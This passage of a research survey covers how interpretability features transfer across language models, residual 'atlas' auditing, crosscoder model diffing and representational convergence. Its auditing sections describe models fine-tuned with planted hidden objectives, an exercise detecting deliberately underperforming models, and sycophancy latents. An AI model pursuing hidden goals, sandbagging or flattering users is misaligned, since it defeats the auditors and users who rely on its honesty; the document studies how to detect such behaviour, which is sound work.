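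The shared space also has a fixed width. OLMo 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, more than the space itself, so the rank limit applies again. After the model's activations were mapped into the space and back, only 73 per cent of their variance remained, compared with about 97 per cent for narrower models attached in the same way. The decoder of a dictionary with 32,768 latents can span all the dimensions of a much wider model.

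### How many labels transfer

*SharedSAE* also checked the labels of 100 sampled latents with FADE, a set of automatic tests that score a label from 0 to 1 on four measures. Clarity is whether the label is specific and unambiguous. Responsiveness is whether the latent is active on what the label describes, and purity is whether it is active on little else. Faithfulness is whether changing the latent changes the model's output as the label suggests.

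Each latent received one label, based on the texts with the strongest joint activation, and the label was tested in all four models. It had a clarity of at least 0.9 in only 10.6 per cent of latent-model pairs. Separate SAEs did no better, at 4.1 to 10.2 per cent, so the low clarity comes from automatic labelling in general, not from sharing a dictionary.

To test whether labels transferred between models, the researchers kept those that were clear in at least one model and scored them in all four. They also wrote four labels for each latent, one from each model's strongest activations, and kept the clearest.

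| | Latents kept | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared label | 17.2% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Clearest of four labels | 30.0% | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Labels that were clear in one model thus stayed fairly clear in the others. The averages include the model in which the label was originally clear, so the scores for the other models must be somewhat lower. The averages also come from only about 17 and 30 latents. A purity of 0.4 means that even these latents often respond to things their labels don't mention.

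One latent received a label for the word "should" based on every model's activations. Another was labelled "handheld gps usage" based on OLMo's activations, but Llama's led to a label for words beginning with "a" or "the". The latent has the same number in both models, but someone who read only one of these labels would be misinformed about what it represents in the other model.

A second test gave much better results on a more favourable sample. The researchers picked 90 latents that all four models used often and whose activations agreed well across models. For each latent, they wrote a separate label from each model's strongest activations and compared the four labels only at the end. For 88 of the 90, all four labels described the same concept. The selection partly explains this, because a latent that is most active on the same passages in every model will get similar labels. Most of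 these latents were for words, phrases or grammar, and only 15 were for abstract topics or patterns of discourse.

The researchers also took concepts reported in earlier interpretability work and looked for a shared latent for each. They wrote eight pairs of texts for each of 13 groups of concepts and required a latent to distinguish the pairs in all four models. It also had to be active on the right kind of passage in ordinary text. Most candidates failed. The six they report include latents for positive appraisal, in both English and French, and for expressions of uncertainty. Six is a small number for a lasting catalogue of important features, though some of the missing concepts may be present as combinations of latents.

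### The same latent with different effects

A latent's effects on the output transfer less well than its label. For shared labels, faithfulness scores correlated across models at only 0.37, compared with at least 0.92 for the other three scores. The researchers then used two further scores. Across pairs of models, the correlations averaged 0.52 for how well a latent reflects the model's input and 0.48 for how it affects the output.

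A perfect correlation between output scores would show only that latents with a strong effect in one model have a strong effect in the other. The effects themselves could be different. A more direct test was to add each latent's direction to the activations and list the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched latents. This underestimates the similarity, because two models can express one concept in different words. A latent for geological layers made Gemma more likely to produce "sedimentary" and similar words, and Qwen3 more likely to produce their Chinese equivalents. But some latents for word fragments promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

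Steering worked in all four models for some latents. The researchers steered with 12 of them, setting the strength relative to each latent's strong activations. At normal strength, the share of continuations about the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, and the text remained about as coherent as before. At double strength, the share rose by 30 to 42 points, but the text became visibly less coherent. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

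Latents for broad topics, such as geology and religion, steered the models most reliably. Latents that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, didn't steer any of the models at any strength. Someone who wants to reuse a shared latent for steering would need to test it in the new model first, even if its label is correct there.

### Small models, English text and one layer

The results for the shared dictionary come from models with at most 2 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues attached larger models, with up to 14.8 billion, but in those models they didn't test labels with FADE or measure the effects of their SAE's latents. Neither project attached a model many times larger than its starting models and then checked the meaning of individual latents, though researchers would face that situation with a much more capable successor.

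The researchers trained the shared dictionary almost entirely on English text and make no claims about other languages. This may matter a great deal, because the Czech steering vectors transferred badly when Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on English web pages. Only one of the attached models had gone through post-training, so the result for chat models rests on a single case.

The dictionary covers one layer in each model, about 85 per cent of the way through. In an earlier version trained at about half depth, the shared dictionary explained 92 to 96 per cent as much variance as the separate SAEs, and one model's latents rebuilt another's activations somewhat better. The method therefore isn't limited to late layers, but each layer needs its own dictionary and labels. Puri and colleagues mapped several layers of Llama to a single layer of Gemma, which saves labelling but assumes that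 a concept looks similar at every depth.

Freezing the dictionary also fixes the number of latents. If a new model represents a feature that none of the original models did, its encoder and decoder must spread it over several existing latents, put it in a latent that is otherwise rarely active, or leave it out. In the second case, the new feature would appear under an old label. The median correlations used to check the attached models wouldn't reveal a few such latents among 32,768.

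## Finding what the old features do not explain

When a frozen dictionary's reconstruction misses features of a new model, researchers can look for them by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation and studying the remainder, which they call the residual. This residual is unrelated to the residual stream.

### A second dictionary for the residual

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) presents an auditing method based on this subtraction. The method starts with a panel of models that researchers have already studied. For each token $x$, one encoder reads the activations of all the panel models and produces a single sparse list of latent activations, $z(x)$, much as a crosscoder does. Each panel model has its own decoder. Researchers label the latents once and freeze this dictionary, which is called the atlas.

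To attach a new model, they run it and the panel on the same neutral text. They then use ridge regression to fit one matrix $D$, so that $Dz(x)$ approximates the new model's activation $h(x)$. The residual is

$$r(x) = h(x) - Dz(x),$$

and they train a second, smaller SAE on it. The atlas latents keep their old labels, while the residual latents need new ones.

The list $z(x)$ comes entirely from the panel's activations, so a good fit shows that the panel's features predict the new model's activations, not that the new model uses them. Suppose the atlas has separate latents for chess and Go, but the new model represents only board games, along a direction $g$ with strength 1 for either game. The regression gives both latents the column $g$, and the fit is perfect. An audit would list chess and Go as two features of a model that doesn't distinguish them. Steering wouldn't expose the mistake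 either, because adding $g$ could make the model write about both games.

Steering can at least show that a fitted direction affects a model's behaviour. Wu and Che chose ten atlas latents related to refusal and added their fitted directions to two newly attached models. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 28 to 58 per cent in Mistral and from 74 to 98 per cent in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

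### Attaching Mistral and Qwen

Wu and Che used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, each with 65,536 latents, and then attached the missing model. They replaced that model's activations with the atlas reconstruction and measured the change in its next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. Mistral's divergence was 0.43, about the same as for the worst-fitting model that the atlas was trained on. Qwen's was 1.25, roughly seven times its value when Qwen was included in the training.

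Each of the two models was on the panel of the other atlas, which allows a direct comparison:

| | Rise in next-token loss | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, on the panel | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Mistral, held out | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Qwen, on the panel | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen, held out | 1.04 | 0.73 |

Wu and Che interpret Qwen's poor fit as a measure of how much of Qwen lies outside the panel's coverage. Holding Qwen out worsens the loss far more than holding Mistral out, which supports this interpretation. The unexplained variance does not support it, because it rises less when Qwen is held out (0.20) than when Mistral is (0.24). Much of Qwen's large residual is present even when the atlas is trained on Qwen.

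Holding a model out also removes any features that only this model has from the atlas, and the encoder can no longer take the model's activations as input. The second change probably matters a lot, since the fit to attached models in the *SharedSAE* experiments was much worse with only a new decoder than with both a new encoder and a new decoder. A large residual may therefore contain much that the old dictionary could have described.

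### New features and poor reconstruction

An SAE leaves some activity unexplained even in the model it was trained on. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a small second SAE on the errors an existing one made on specialised text. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the explained variance from 0.46 to 0.73 on Russian text and from 0.57 to 0.72 on chemistry, while results on ordinary English text hardly changed. Qwen did not change, so the 1,024 added latents captured features the first SAE had missed rather than features Qwen had just acquired. Wu and Che trained their atlases on English web text, so the atlases probably have similar gaps.

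The residual also contains errors that don't correspond to any missing feature. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) separated these by fitting a linear map to predict the SAE's error from the activation. If the dictionary lacks a feature with its own direction, the error should contain the activation's component along that direction, which a linear map can predict. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 models, the map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error.

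In the middle layers, the part that the map couldn't predict stayed about the same size as the SAEs got wider. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less well and had less interpretable latents, so that part probably contains fewer missing features. An auditor could use the same split to decide which part of an atlas residual to study first, although the predictable part would still contain both new features and old ones that the dictionary had missed.

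For Qwen, even the size of the residual is hard to interpret. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for about 99.9 per cent of the variance in Qwen2.5 7B's activations, because a few entries are enormous. If that direction has a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w}.$$

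The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance in Qwen's activations but left unexplained 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error in the remaining variance by about a third.

Wu and Che calculated the figures in the table per dimension, which should limit the influence of the enormous entries. The choice of measure may also explain why they report that 0.59 of Mistral's variance is unexplained in this test but only 0.117 in another. In any case, if SAEs made for Qwen alone miss a third of its ordinary variation, a large residual left by other models' features is weak evidence that Qwen has many new features.

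New features can also be missing from the residual. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a "labrador" feature that is present only when "dog" is. If an optimal dictionary has a latent for "dog", it has to mix the labrador direction into that latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

The fitted matrix $D$ can absorb new features in the same way. Suppose the atlas's chess latent has strength 1 on every chess text, and the new model represents chess along $g$ but adds a new direction $v$ on half of those texts. The regression gives the chess latent the column $g + 0.5v$, so the residual is $0.5v$ on the texts with $v$ and $-0.5v$ on the rest. If the model added $v$ to every chess text, the column would include all of $v$ and the residual would be zero. Fitting $D$ on text where the new behaviour is rare reduces this risk.

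Conversely, an old feature can appear in the residual if the new model uses it in a new context. If the new model represents chess while reading a coded message that the panel models can't decode, the atlas's chess latent is zero and the chess direction stays in the residual. An auditor would want to know about this, even though chess isn't a new concept. Comparing the residual latents' directions with the columns of $D$ would reveal some of these cases.

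A clear label also does not prove that a residual latent is a real feature. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with parts frozen at their random initial values during training had latents almost as interpretable as those of fully trained SAEs.

### Three planted objectives

The best evidence that the residual can contain something new comes from objectives that Wu and Che planted in models. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral and Qwen to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, or to advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each copy, they fitted $D$ on neutral text. They then collected answers to prompts that brought out the objective and to control prompts, trained a residual SAE on both sets, and ranked its latents by how much more active they were on answers to the first kind of prompt.

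A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three with each model. Wu and Che also tried two alternatives on Mistral, but not on Qwen. The first relevant latent ranked 12th on average with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder trained on Mistral and Llama.

This was an easy version of the auditor's task, because Wu and Che already knew which prompts would bring out the objective. An auditor who didn't know about Lunaria Mousse would have no reason to compare answers about desserts with other answers. The comparison with the alternatives also favoured their method. In the dessert test on Mistral, more than half of the residual SAE's 17,056 training tokens came from answers that brought out the objective. The alternatives used 400 million tokens each, so such answers can have made up only a small part of their training text, unless the researchers repeated them many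 times. Training an ordinary SAE on the same few transcripts would show how much of the advantage comes from subtracting the atlas.

Once found, the residual SAE's relevant latents did not separate the two sets of answers any better than those of the alternatives. Its top six latents were typically 8.5 times as active on the planted objective as on the controls, compared with 9.7 times for the ordinary SAE and 10.7 for the crosscoder.

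Wu and Che also subtracted the directions of the top six residual latents while the models wrote their answers. The objective appeared in 59 per cent of answers at strength 14, 5 per cent at strength 15, and none at strength 16. Wu and Che warn that this subtraction can make answers generic. The sudden drop could mean that it disrupted the answers rather than removing only the objective. The control answers never contained the objective, so its absence after the subtraction doesn't show that they were otherwise unharmed.

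Planted objectives may be unusually easy to find. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites an argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are too easy to detect to be realistic tests of auditing. It also describes a harder exercise in which auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming. They classified only one of the five correctly.

### Political framing in Qwen

Wu and Che then studied the ordinary Qwen2.5, with no planted objective, by comparing 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones. The atlas latents covered shared political topics, such as demonstrations and media regulation. The residual added a group of latents for emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights.

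Subtracting the directions of the top six residual latents reduced Qwen's refusals on one set of political prompts from 100 to 64 per cent. On another set, it reduced the share of answers with a law-and-order framing from 100 to 42 per cent. Answers to 100 prompts about subjects such as mathematics and recipes hardly changed.

Whether the framing counts as new depends on which models are in the panel. The atlas used for Qwen came from Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, all trained by Western developers. Wu and Che point out that a panel with models closer to Qwen might reconstruct the same framing, which would remove it from the residual even though Qwen had not changed. Qwen's residual is also not the only one with political content. Mistral's residual, computed with Qwen on the panel, contained political latents too, including a group about denying protest permits in the name of public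 order.

### Reserving latents for each model

Researchers can use a crosscoder to look for differences between two models without a panel, because a latent whose direction is almost zero in one model may represent a feature that only the other has. However, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that crosscoder training favours shared features.

Suppose representing a feature reduces the squared error by 1 in each model that has it and adds a sparsity penalty of 0.4 per model. A latent for a feature shared by both models then lowers the total loss by $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$, while a latent for a feature exclusive to one model lowers it by $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. If there are too few latents to represent every feature, training favors the shared ones. An exclusive latent can lower the loss further by representing several features at once, but it is then active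 more often and harder to interpret. In a comparison of a small Claude model with its fine-tuned version, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found no such difference in simulated data when the dictionary had far more latents than features.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address this with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary into three parts before training. With $I_S$ for the shared latents and $I_A$ and $I_B$ for those reserved for models A and B, the reconstructions are

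$$\hat x^A = \sum_{i \in I_S \cup I_A} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat x^B = \sum_{i \in I_S \cup I_B} f_i\, d_i^B,$$

where $f_i$ is a latent's activation and $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are its directions. A latent reserved for A has no direction in B, so it can't improve the loss by becoming shared.

Reserving a latent for one model makes the latent exclusive to that model, but the feature it represents may still exist in both. For example, both models could represent chess, A with one of its reserved latents and B with one of its own. In simulated data with 2,048 known features, 102 of them exclusive, the DFC found more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder, especially with a small dictionary. It usually also produced more false positives, which were either shared features or latents that matched no feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because an auditor can test and discard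 a false positive but won't know to investigate a feature that was missed.

### What the reserved latents contained

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, using 131,072 latents and reserving 5 per cent of them for each model. The shared latents aligned the two models. The researchers rebuilt a Llama steering direction for sycophancy from the ten closest shared latents, using Qwen's directions for those latents. The rebuilt direction made Qwen sycophantic in a similar way.

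One of the latents reserved for Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it answered more truthfully when the researchers suppressed this latent and produced propaganda when they amplified it. A latent reserved for Llama made it assert American superiority. A standard crosscoder found a version of the Party latent that was less exclusive to Qwen, and it found no latent for American superiority.

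Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. A latent reserved for GPT-OSS controlled refusals over copyright. Suppressing it made the model try to produce song lyrics, though it mostly made them up, and amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features, but they had not known about this one. The DeepSeek model also had a latent for alignment with the Party, but this is not an independent replication because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B.

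These examples are a small selection. A language model picked out latents whose labels suggested possible harm, and the researchers tested some of them by steering. They say most of the latents reserved for one model don't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), all five runs of the Llama and Qwen comparison found the Party latent, and four found the American superiority latent. Narrower latents, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared less consistently. As of March 2026, the researchers had not applied the method to frontier models.

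To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a separate linear map between the models and steered each model with its own version of the feature's direction. A language model rated how similar the effects were, giving the top exclusivity score of 5 when they were completely different. The DFC's reserved latents received a 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder.

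A direction may fail to transfer because the map is poor. One example of a highly exclusive feature is a Llama latent for floating islands. Steering Qwen with the translated direction produced repetitive sentences about "the user" and nothing about islands. Translated directions for question-and-answer dialogue and for legal language had the same effect. The stated formula adds the map's offset to every translated direction, which would push Qwen the same way regardless of the feature. Some high exclusivity scores may therefore reflect this error rather than a real difference between the models.

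Even a correct score measures only how a model represents a concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may have fully learned what alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is. They claim only that Qwen has a direction for it with no linear counterpart in Llama.

### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense one

Differences are harder to interpret when the two models process text in different ways. In a dense model, every token passes through each entire feedforward layer. A mixture-of-experts model divides these layers into "expert" networks and sends each token through only a few. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a small model of each kind from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories.

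A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared, although each latent's directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share, but this doesn't follow from the cosine similarities. Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, as McCann's rotations showed, so even a feature that both models represent should have nearly perpendicular directions in them.

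To solve this, they forced some of the shared latents to have the same direction in both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had introduced this constraint for a model and its fine-tuned version, which largely share the same coordinates. In separately trained models, the constraint excludes most of the features it is meant to capture. This may be why the settings that had worked for fine-tuned models gave poor reconstructions for these models, although Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the problem to greater differences between the models.

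Their best crosscoder explained about 87 per cent of the variance. It had 18,940 latents shared by both models, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. Under their formula, a latent can count as exclusive to one model even if its direction in the other is almost 60 per cent as long. The latents also didn't fall into three clear groups, so the counts depend on where the cut-offs are set.

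Chaudhari and colleagues found few latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model and took this as a sign that it learns fewer and more specialised features. But those latents were active more often than the shared ones, which could equally mean that each covers several unrelated features. The researchers did not check what the latents respond to.

Minder and colleagues offer a more direct check on exclusivity, called latent scaling, for a base model and its chat version. For a latent that seems exclusive to the chat model, with activation $f(x)$ and direction $d$, they find the multiple $\beta$ that minimises

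$$\sum_x \lVert h(x) - \beta f(x)\,d\rVert^2,$$

first with $h$ as the base model's activations and then as the chat model's. If the base model's $\beta$ is near zero compared with the chat model's, the latent is probably exclusive, and if the two are about equal, both models represent the feature.

They then repeat the fit on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model and on its reconstruction error. If the feature appears in the error, the crosscoder failed to reconstruct it in the base model. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents already cover it. For separately trained models, a researcher would first have to translate $d$ into the other model's coordinates, which again risks a poor map.

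### A flaw that every reference model shares

Residuals and reserved latents show only how a new model differs from the reference models. If every model on a panel flatters its users, the atlas will have latents that predict flattery, and a new model's flattery will not stand out in the residual unless it differs in degree. Wu and Che acknowledge that anything all the panel models share counts as normal.

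The blind spot may be even wider, because the atlas has to reconstruct every model in the panel. If even one of them has a flaw, the atlas could learn a latent for it, and the regression can use that latent to predict the same flaw in a new model. Adding models to the panel therefore reduces false alarms but may also hide more real problems.

Comparing two models also does not single out a problem that both have. Anthropic suggests that a DFC comparing an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o with the previous version might have flagged the update's sycophancy. If the previous version had been equally sycophantic, the sycophancy feature would have been among the shared latents.

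Wu and Che discuss using a panel of models already vetted for safety. This would help with flaws the vetting can detect. For other flaws, an auditor would have to search the atlas itself, where a latent for flattery might be labeled something as harmless as "polite replies".

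## Whether more capable models will keep the same features

Most of the models compared so far are small. Olah's sentence about footholds concerns models that nobody has trained yet, so it depends on features persisting as models become more capable. The simplest reason to expect this is that developers train their models on much the same text and for much the same tasks. A model of any size must distinguish French from English to predict web text well, and there is no obvious reason why a more capable model would stop doing so.

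### Three pressures towards a shared representation

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) generalise this argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either would end up representing that world.

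"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three pressures that could lead more capable models to similar representations. A model that has to perform more tasks has fewer representations to choose from, because fewer work for every task. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, while two small models may arrive at different approximations to it. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which makes a large model less likely to use its spare capacity to represent the same things in a needlessly complicated way.

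The argument about size doesn't clearly favour reusing old features. If only large models come close to the best representation, today's features may belong to approximations that later models no longer use. Huh and colleagues write that "each weak model is weak in its own way". Convergence would make an old catalogue of features useful only if the old model was already strong enough to be close to the best representation.

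For an idealised case, they also work out what the end point would be. Some models learn by distinguishing things that occur close together from random pairs. Under certain assumptions, the inner product of two representations in such a model approaches, apart from a constant, the pointwise mutual information

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together. Suppose "chess" and "bishop" each appear in 1 per cent of passages and appear together in 0.2 per cent. Then $K = \log 20$, or about 3.0. If a later training set has more church history, so that "bishop" appears in 3 per cent of passages, $K$ falls to about 1.9, although neither chess nor bishops have changed. *Reality and Practice* makes the general point that this end point is a statistic of the data, so the mathematics doesn't support the philosophical framing about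 an underlying reality. For reuse, this means that convergence depends on later developers choosing similar data.

Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that their derivation assumes every observation corresponds to exactly one state of the world, whereas a caption usually leaves out much of what is in the image. They add that models may be growing more alike partly because researchers favour human-like systems and designs that suit the available hardware. Similarity caused by the hardware might not last if the hardware changed.

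### Measuring convergence by shared neighbours

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They ran the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model. For each pair $i$, they found the $k = 10$ most similar images according to one model, $N_A(i)$, and the 10 most similar captions according to the other, $N_B(i)$. The score is the average overlap,

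$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If three of the ten images nearest to a photo of a lighthouse have captions among the ten nearest to its caption, the photo and its caption score 0.3. The researchers computed the score for every pair of layers and kept the highest.

Language models that predicted text better tended to agree more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also agreed more with one another. But agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap reflects noise or major differences.

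Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that the test was too easy. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the collection to 15 million pairs, the overlap for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable only when they kept the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

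On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the models in the original study predicted newer language models' agreement with vision models worse than guessing the newer models' average would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

### Two replies, and what they leave standing

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the collapse comes at least partly from a change of scale. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 per cent, while ten out of 15 million are less than the nearest 0.0001 per cent. The two tests therefore measure agreement at different distances, and a pair of models can pass one and fail the other. This is correct, but it mostly restates Koepke and colleagues' distinction between coarse and fine agreement. It also doesn't explain why pairs of language models or pairs of vision models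 kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same enlarged collections.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, defend the trend instead. They tested 21 language models and found that the correlation between agreement with a vision model and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, depended on the captions used. The correlation was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human-written ones. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the human-written captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning showed no significant correlation with agreement. All these comparisons used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they support the trend only for coarse agreement.

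Researchers also disagree about whether models converge only on which inputs are close neighbours or also on the overall geometry of their representations. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects similarity scores for chance by shuffling which inputs go together. After this correction, measures of overall geometry largely stop rising with model size, while measures of shared neighbours keep rising. Shi and colleagues show that the correction can cause this difference when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers. In one family of models, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They consider global convergence an open question.

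You and colleagues separate which items are related from how far apart they are. They give each pair of neighbours shared by both models a weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the distances between the two items in each model, after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. Distances of 0.50 and 0.55 give a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$ but only about 0.00007 at $\tau = 0.01$. As the test became stricter, agreement fell and its rise with model capability flattened. Since the strict version gives almost no credit for distances that differ by a tenth, it shows that models don't converge on exact distances, not that their distances are unrelated.

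Most of this dispute concerns comparisons between images and text, which are harder than comparing an old language model with its successor. For comparing language models, a control in Koepke and colleagues' study is better evidence. Six language models from different families read descriptions of images, and within each category of image they largely agreed on which descriptions were most alike, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The disputed results would matter more if a successor learned mainly from video or robotic sensors instead of text.

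### Similar geometry, different features

Even a correlation of 0.98 between two models' overall geometry wouldn't show that they share a particular feature. A common measure of overall similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two models' activations on the same texts, with one row per text and the averages subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

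Suppose each model has two dimensions. The first has a variance of 9 and represents the topic of the text identically in both models. The second has a variance of 1 and represents deception in model A but something unrelated in model B. The topic contributes $9^2 = 81$ to the numerator of CKA, and deception contributes nothing. Each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt{9^2 + 1^2}$, so CKA is $81/82$, or about 0.99, even though model B lacks a feature that accounts for a tenth of model A's variance.

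Real comparisons have the same weakness. Koepke and colleagues found that three directions of variation accounted for 80 per cent of the weight in CKA in their data. Agreement between images and text was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only those three directions, and fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that, after the best rotation, an image model and a text model correlate at 0.70 along the text model's main direction of variation but at only about 0.1 along the 60th. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions capture most of the agreement, though the language models have 1,536 to 5,120. A rare feature that matters for safety is likely to lie outside the dominant directions.

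Lan and colleagues' comparison of two Gemma models is consistent with this, because the distances between matched latents' directions agreed only loosely across the models. Models may therefore agree closely about whole texts, as Koepke and colleagues' six language models did, and still have dictionaries that are laid out differently. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) traces this to a difference in assumptions. Aligning whole spaces assumes only that they match after some simple transformation, while dictionary learning also assumes that few concepts are active at once.

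Conversely, models can share every feature and have different geometries, because a linear output layer can compensate for any invertible linear change $V$ to the activations it reads, such as a rotation. Neither the task nor the data determines which of the resulting versions a model learns. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear network, the random starting weights can determine the version, so training on more data doesn't make two runs agree, but adding weight decay does. Ziyin and Chuang's *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* shows that, for a related class of deep linear networks, a standard training method leads to the same representation up to a rotation, even though most of the equally good solutions don't match in this way. Real language models are not linear, but the proofs show that whether models converge on the same representation can depend on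 how developers train them as well as on what they learn. Such a difference is harmless for reuse if the researcher fits a linear map between the models, since the map can undo $V$.

Two models' features can also be similar without representing the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If one model has a feature for chess and another has a feature for "chess or Go", the two features will agree perfectly on any sample of text without Go.

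### When one model's variable must be expressible in another's

Another argument that features will persist is based on the structure of the world rather than the similarity of models. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when a variable in one agent's model of the world is guaranteed to be a function of the variables in another's. "Latent" here has its statistical meaning of an unobserved variable, not an entry in an SAE's dictionary.

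Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that both agents observe, such as two pages of a book. Let $\Lambda_A$ be the old model's unobserved variable and $\Lambda_B$ the new model's. The guarantee has three conditions:

1. Both models make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$.
2. Each model's variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the variable is known. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.
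3. Either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda_A$. They call this redundancy.

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. If $\Lambda_A$ is a natural latent, then $\Lambda_B$ determines it, whatever else the new model represents. This is because the two pages vary independently once $\Lambda_B$ is known, but each page still determines $\Lambda_A$, so both must give the same value for it. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so $\Lambda_B$ must determine $\Lambda_A$.

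No weaker condition would give the old model this guarantee. The new model might use $X_1$ itself as its variable, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent given $X_1$. $\Lambda_A$ would then be a function of that variable only if $X_1$ alone determines $\Lambda_A$. The new model might instead use $X_2$, so $X_2$ alone must also determine $\Lambda_A$.

The theorem also applies when its conditions hold only approximately, which Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with a coin of unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was in the majority, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates between the two batches, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because it can almost always be inferred from the second batch. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the remaining uncertainty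 about that majority averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Most of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins.

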